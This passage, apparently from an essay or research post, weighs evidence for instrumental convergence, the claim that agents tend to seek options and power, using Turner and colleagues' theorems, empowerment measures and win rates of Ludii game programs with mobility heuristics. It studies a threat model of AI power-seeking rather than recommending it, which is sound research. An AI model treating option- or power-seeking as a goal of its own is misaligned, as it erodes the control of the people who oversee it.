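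Looking further ahead does not entirely fix the count. In a simple world without chance, a measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in exactly *n* steps. Turner and colleagues show that it can keep alternating between odd and even *n*, much as relative mobility in GDL changes with search depth. It can also give two states the same score even though only one lets the agent make two choices independently.

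The theorem is also about optimal agents, whereas the programs play far from optimally and may be unable to use the options they have. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two routes. One leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The other leads to three, but reaching two of those requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. If the value of each final state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent would average 0.67 from the first route and 0.75 from the second. An agent that could not find the rare actions would average only 0.5 from the second, so it should take the route with fewer outcomes. Similarly, a program that searches two moves ahead often has many legal moves but cannot tell which are good.

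The players' weakness could bias the result in either direction. Better players would make more use of their options, which might increase the value of mobility. They would also recognise when the goal required something other than mobility, which might reduce it.

### How much support the games give

Even so, the Ludii result is evidence for a modest version of the claim, and few arguments about instrumental convergence are backed by a comparable measurement. A preference for more moves, fixed before anyone looked at the goal, raised the average win rate by about nine percentage points over having no preference, and a preference for fewer moves lowered it. The programs had to give up other moves to gain mobility, so the result is evidence about whether options are worth pursuing as well as whether they are useful to have.

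The win rates are much weaker evidence about most possible goals, because they come from games whose goals people designed, while the mathematics works best when goals are random. In designed games, mobility may help because it correlates with having more pieces or because blocking the opponent wins, and an arbitrary goal would reward neither. A believer in convergence could fairly answer that real agents will not have arbitrary goals either, but the case would then depend on what goals real agents have, rather than on how many possible goals favour options.

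Preferring fewer moves was the best single heuristic in 13 games, and choosing a heuristic for each game from its rules won about 13 points more than always using mobility. But a programmer who has to choose a heuristic before seeing the goal would still benefit from the nine-point gain from mobility.
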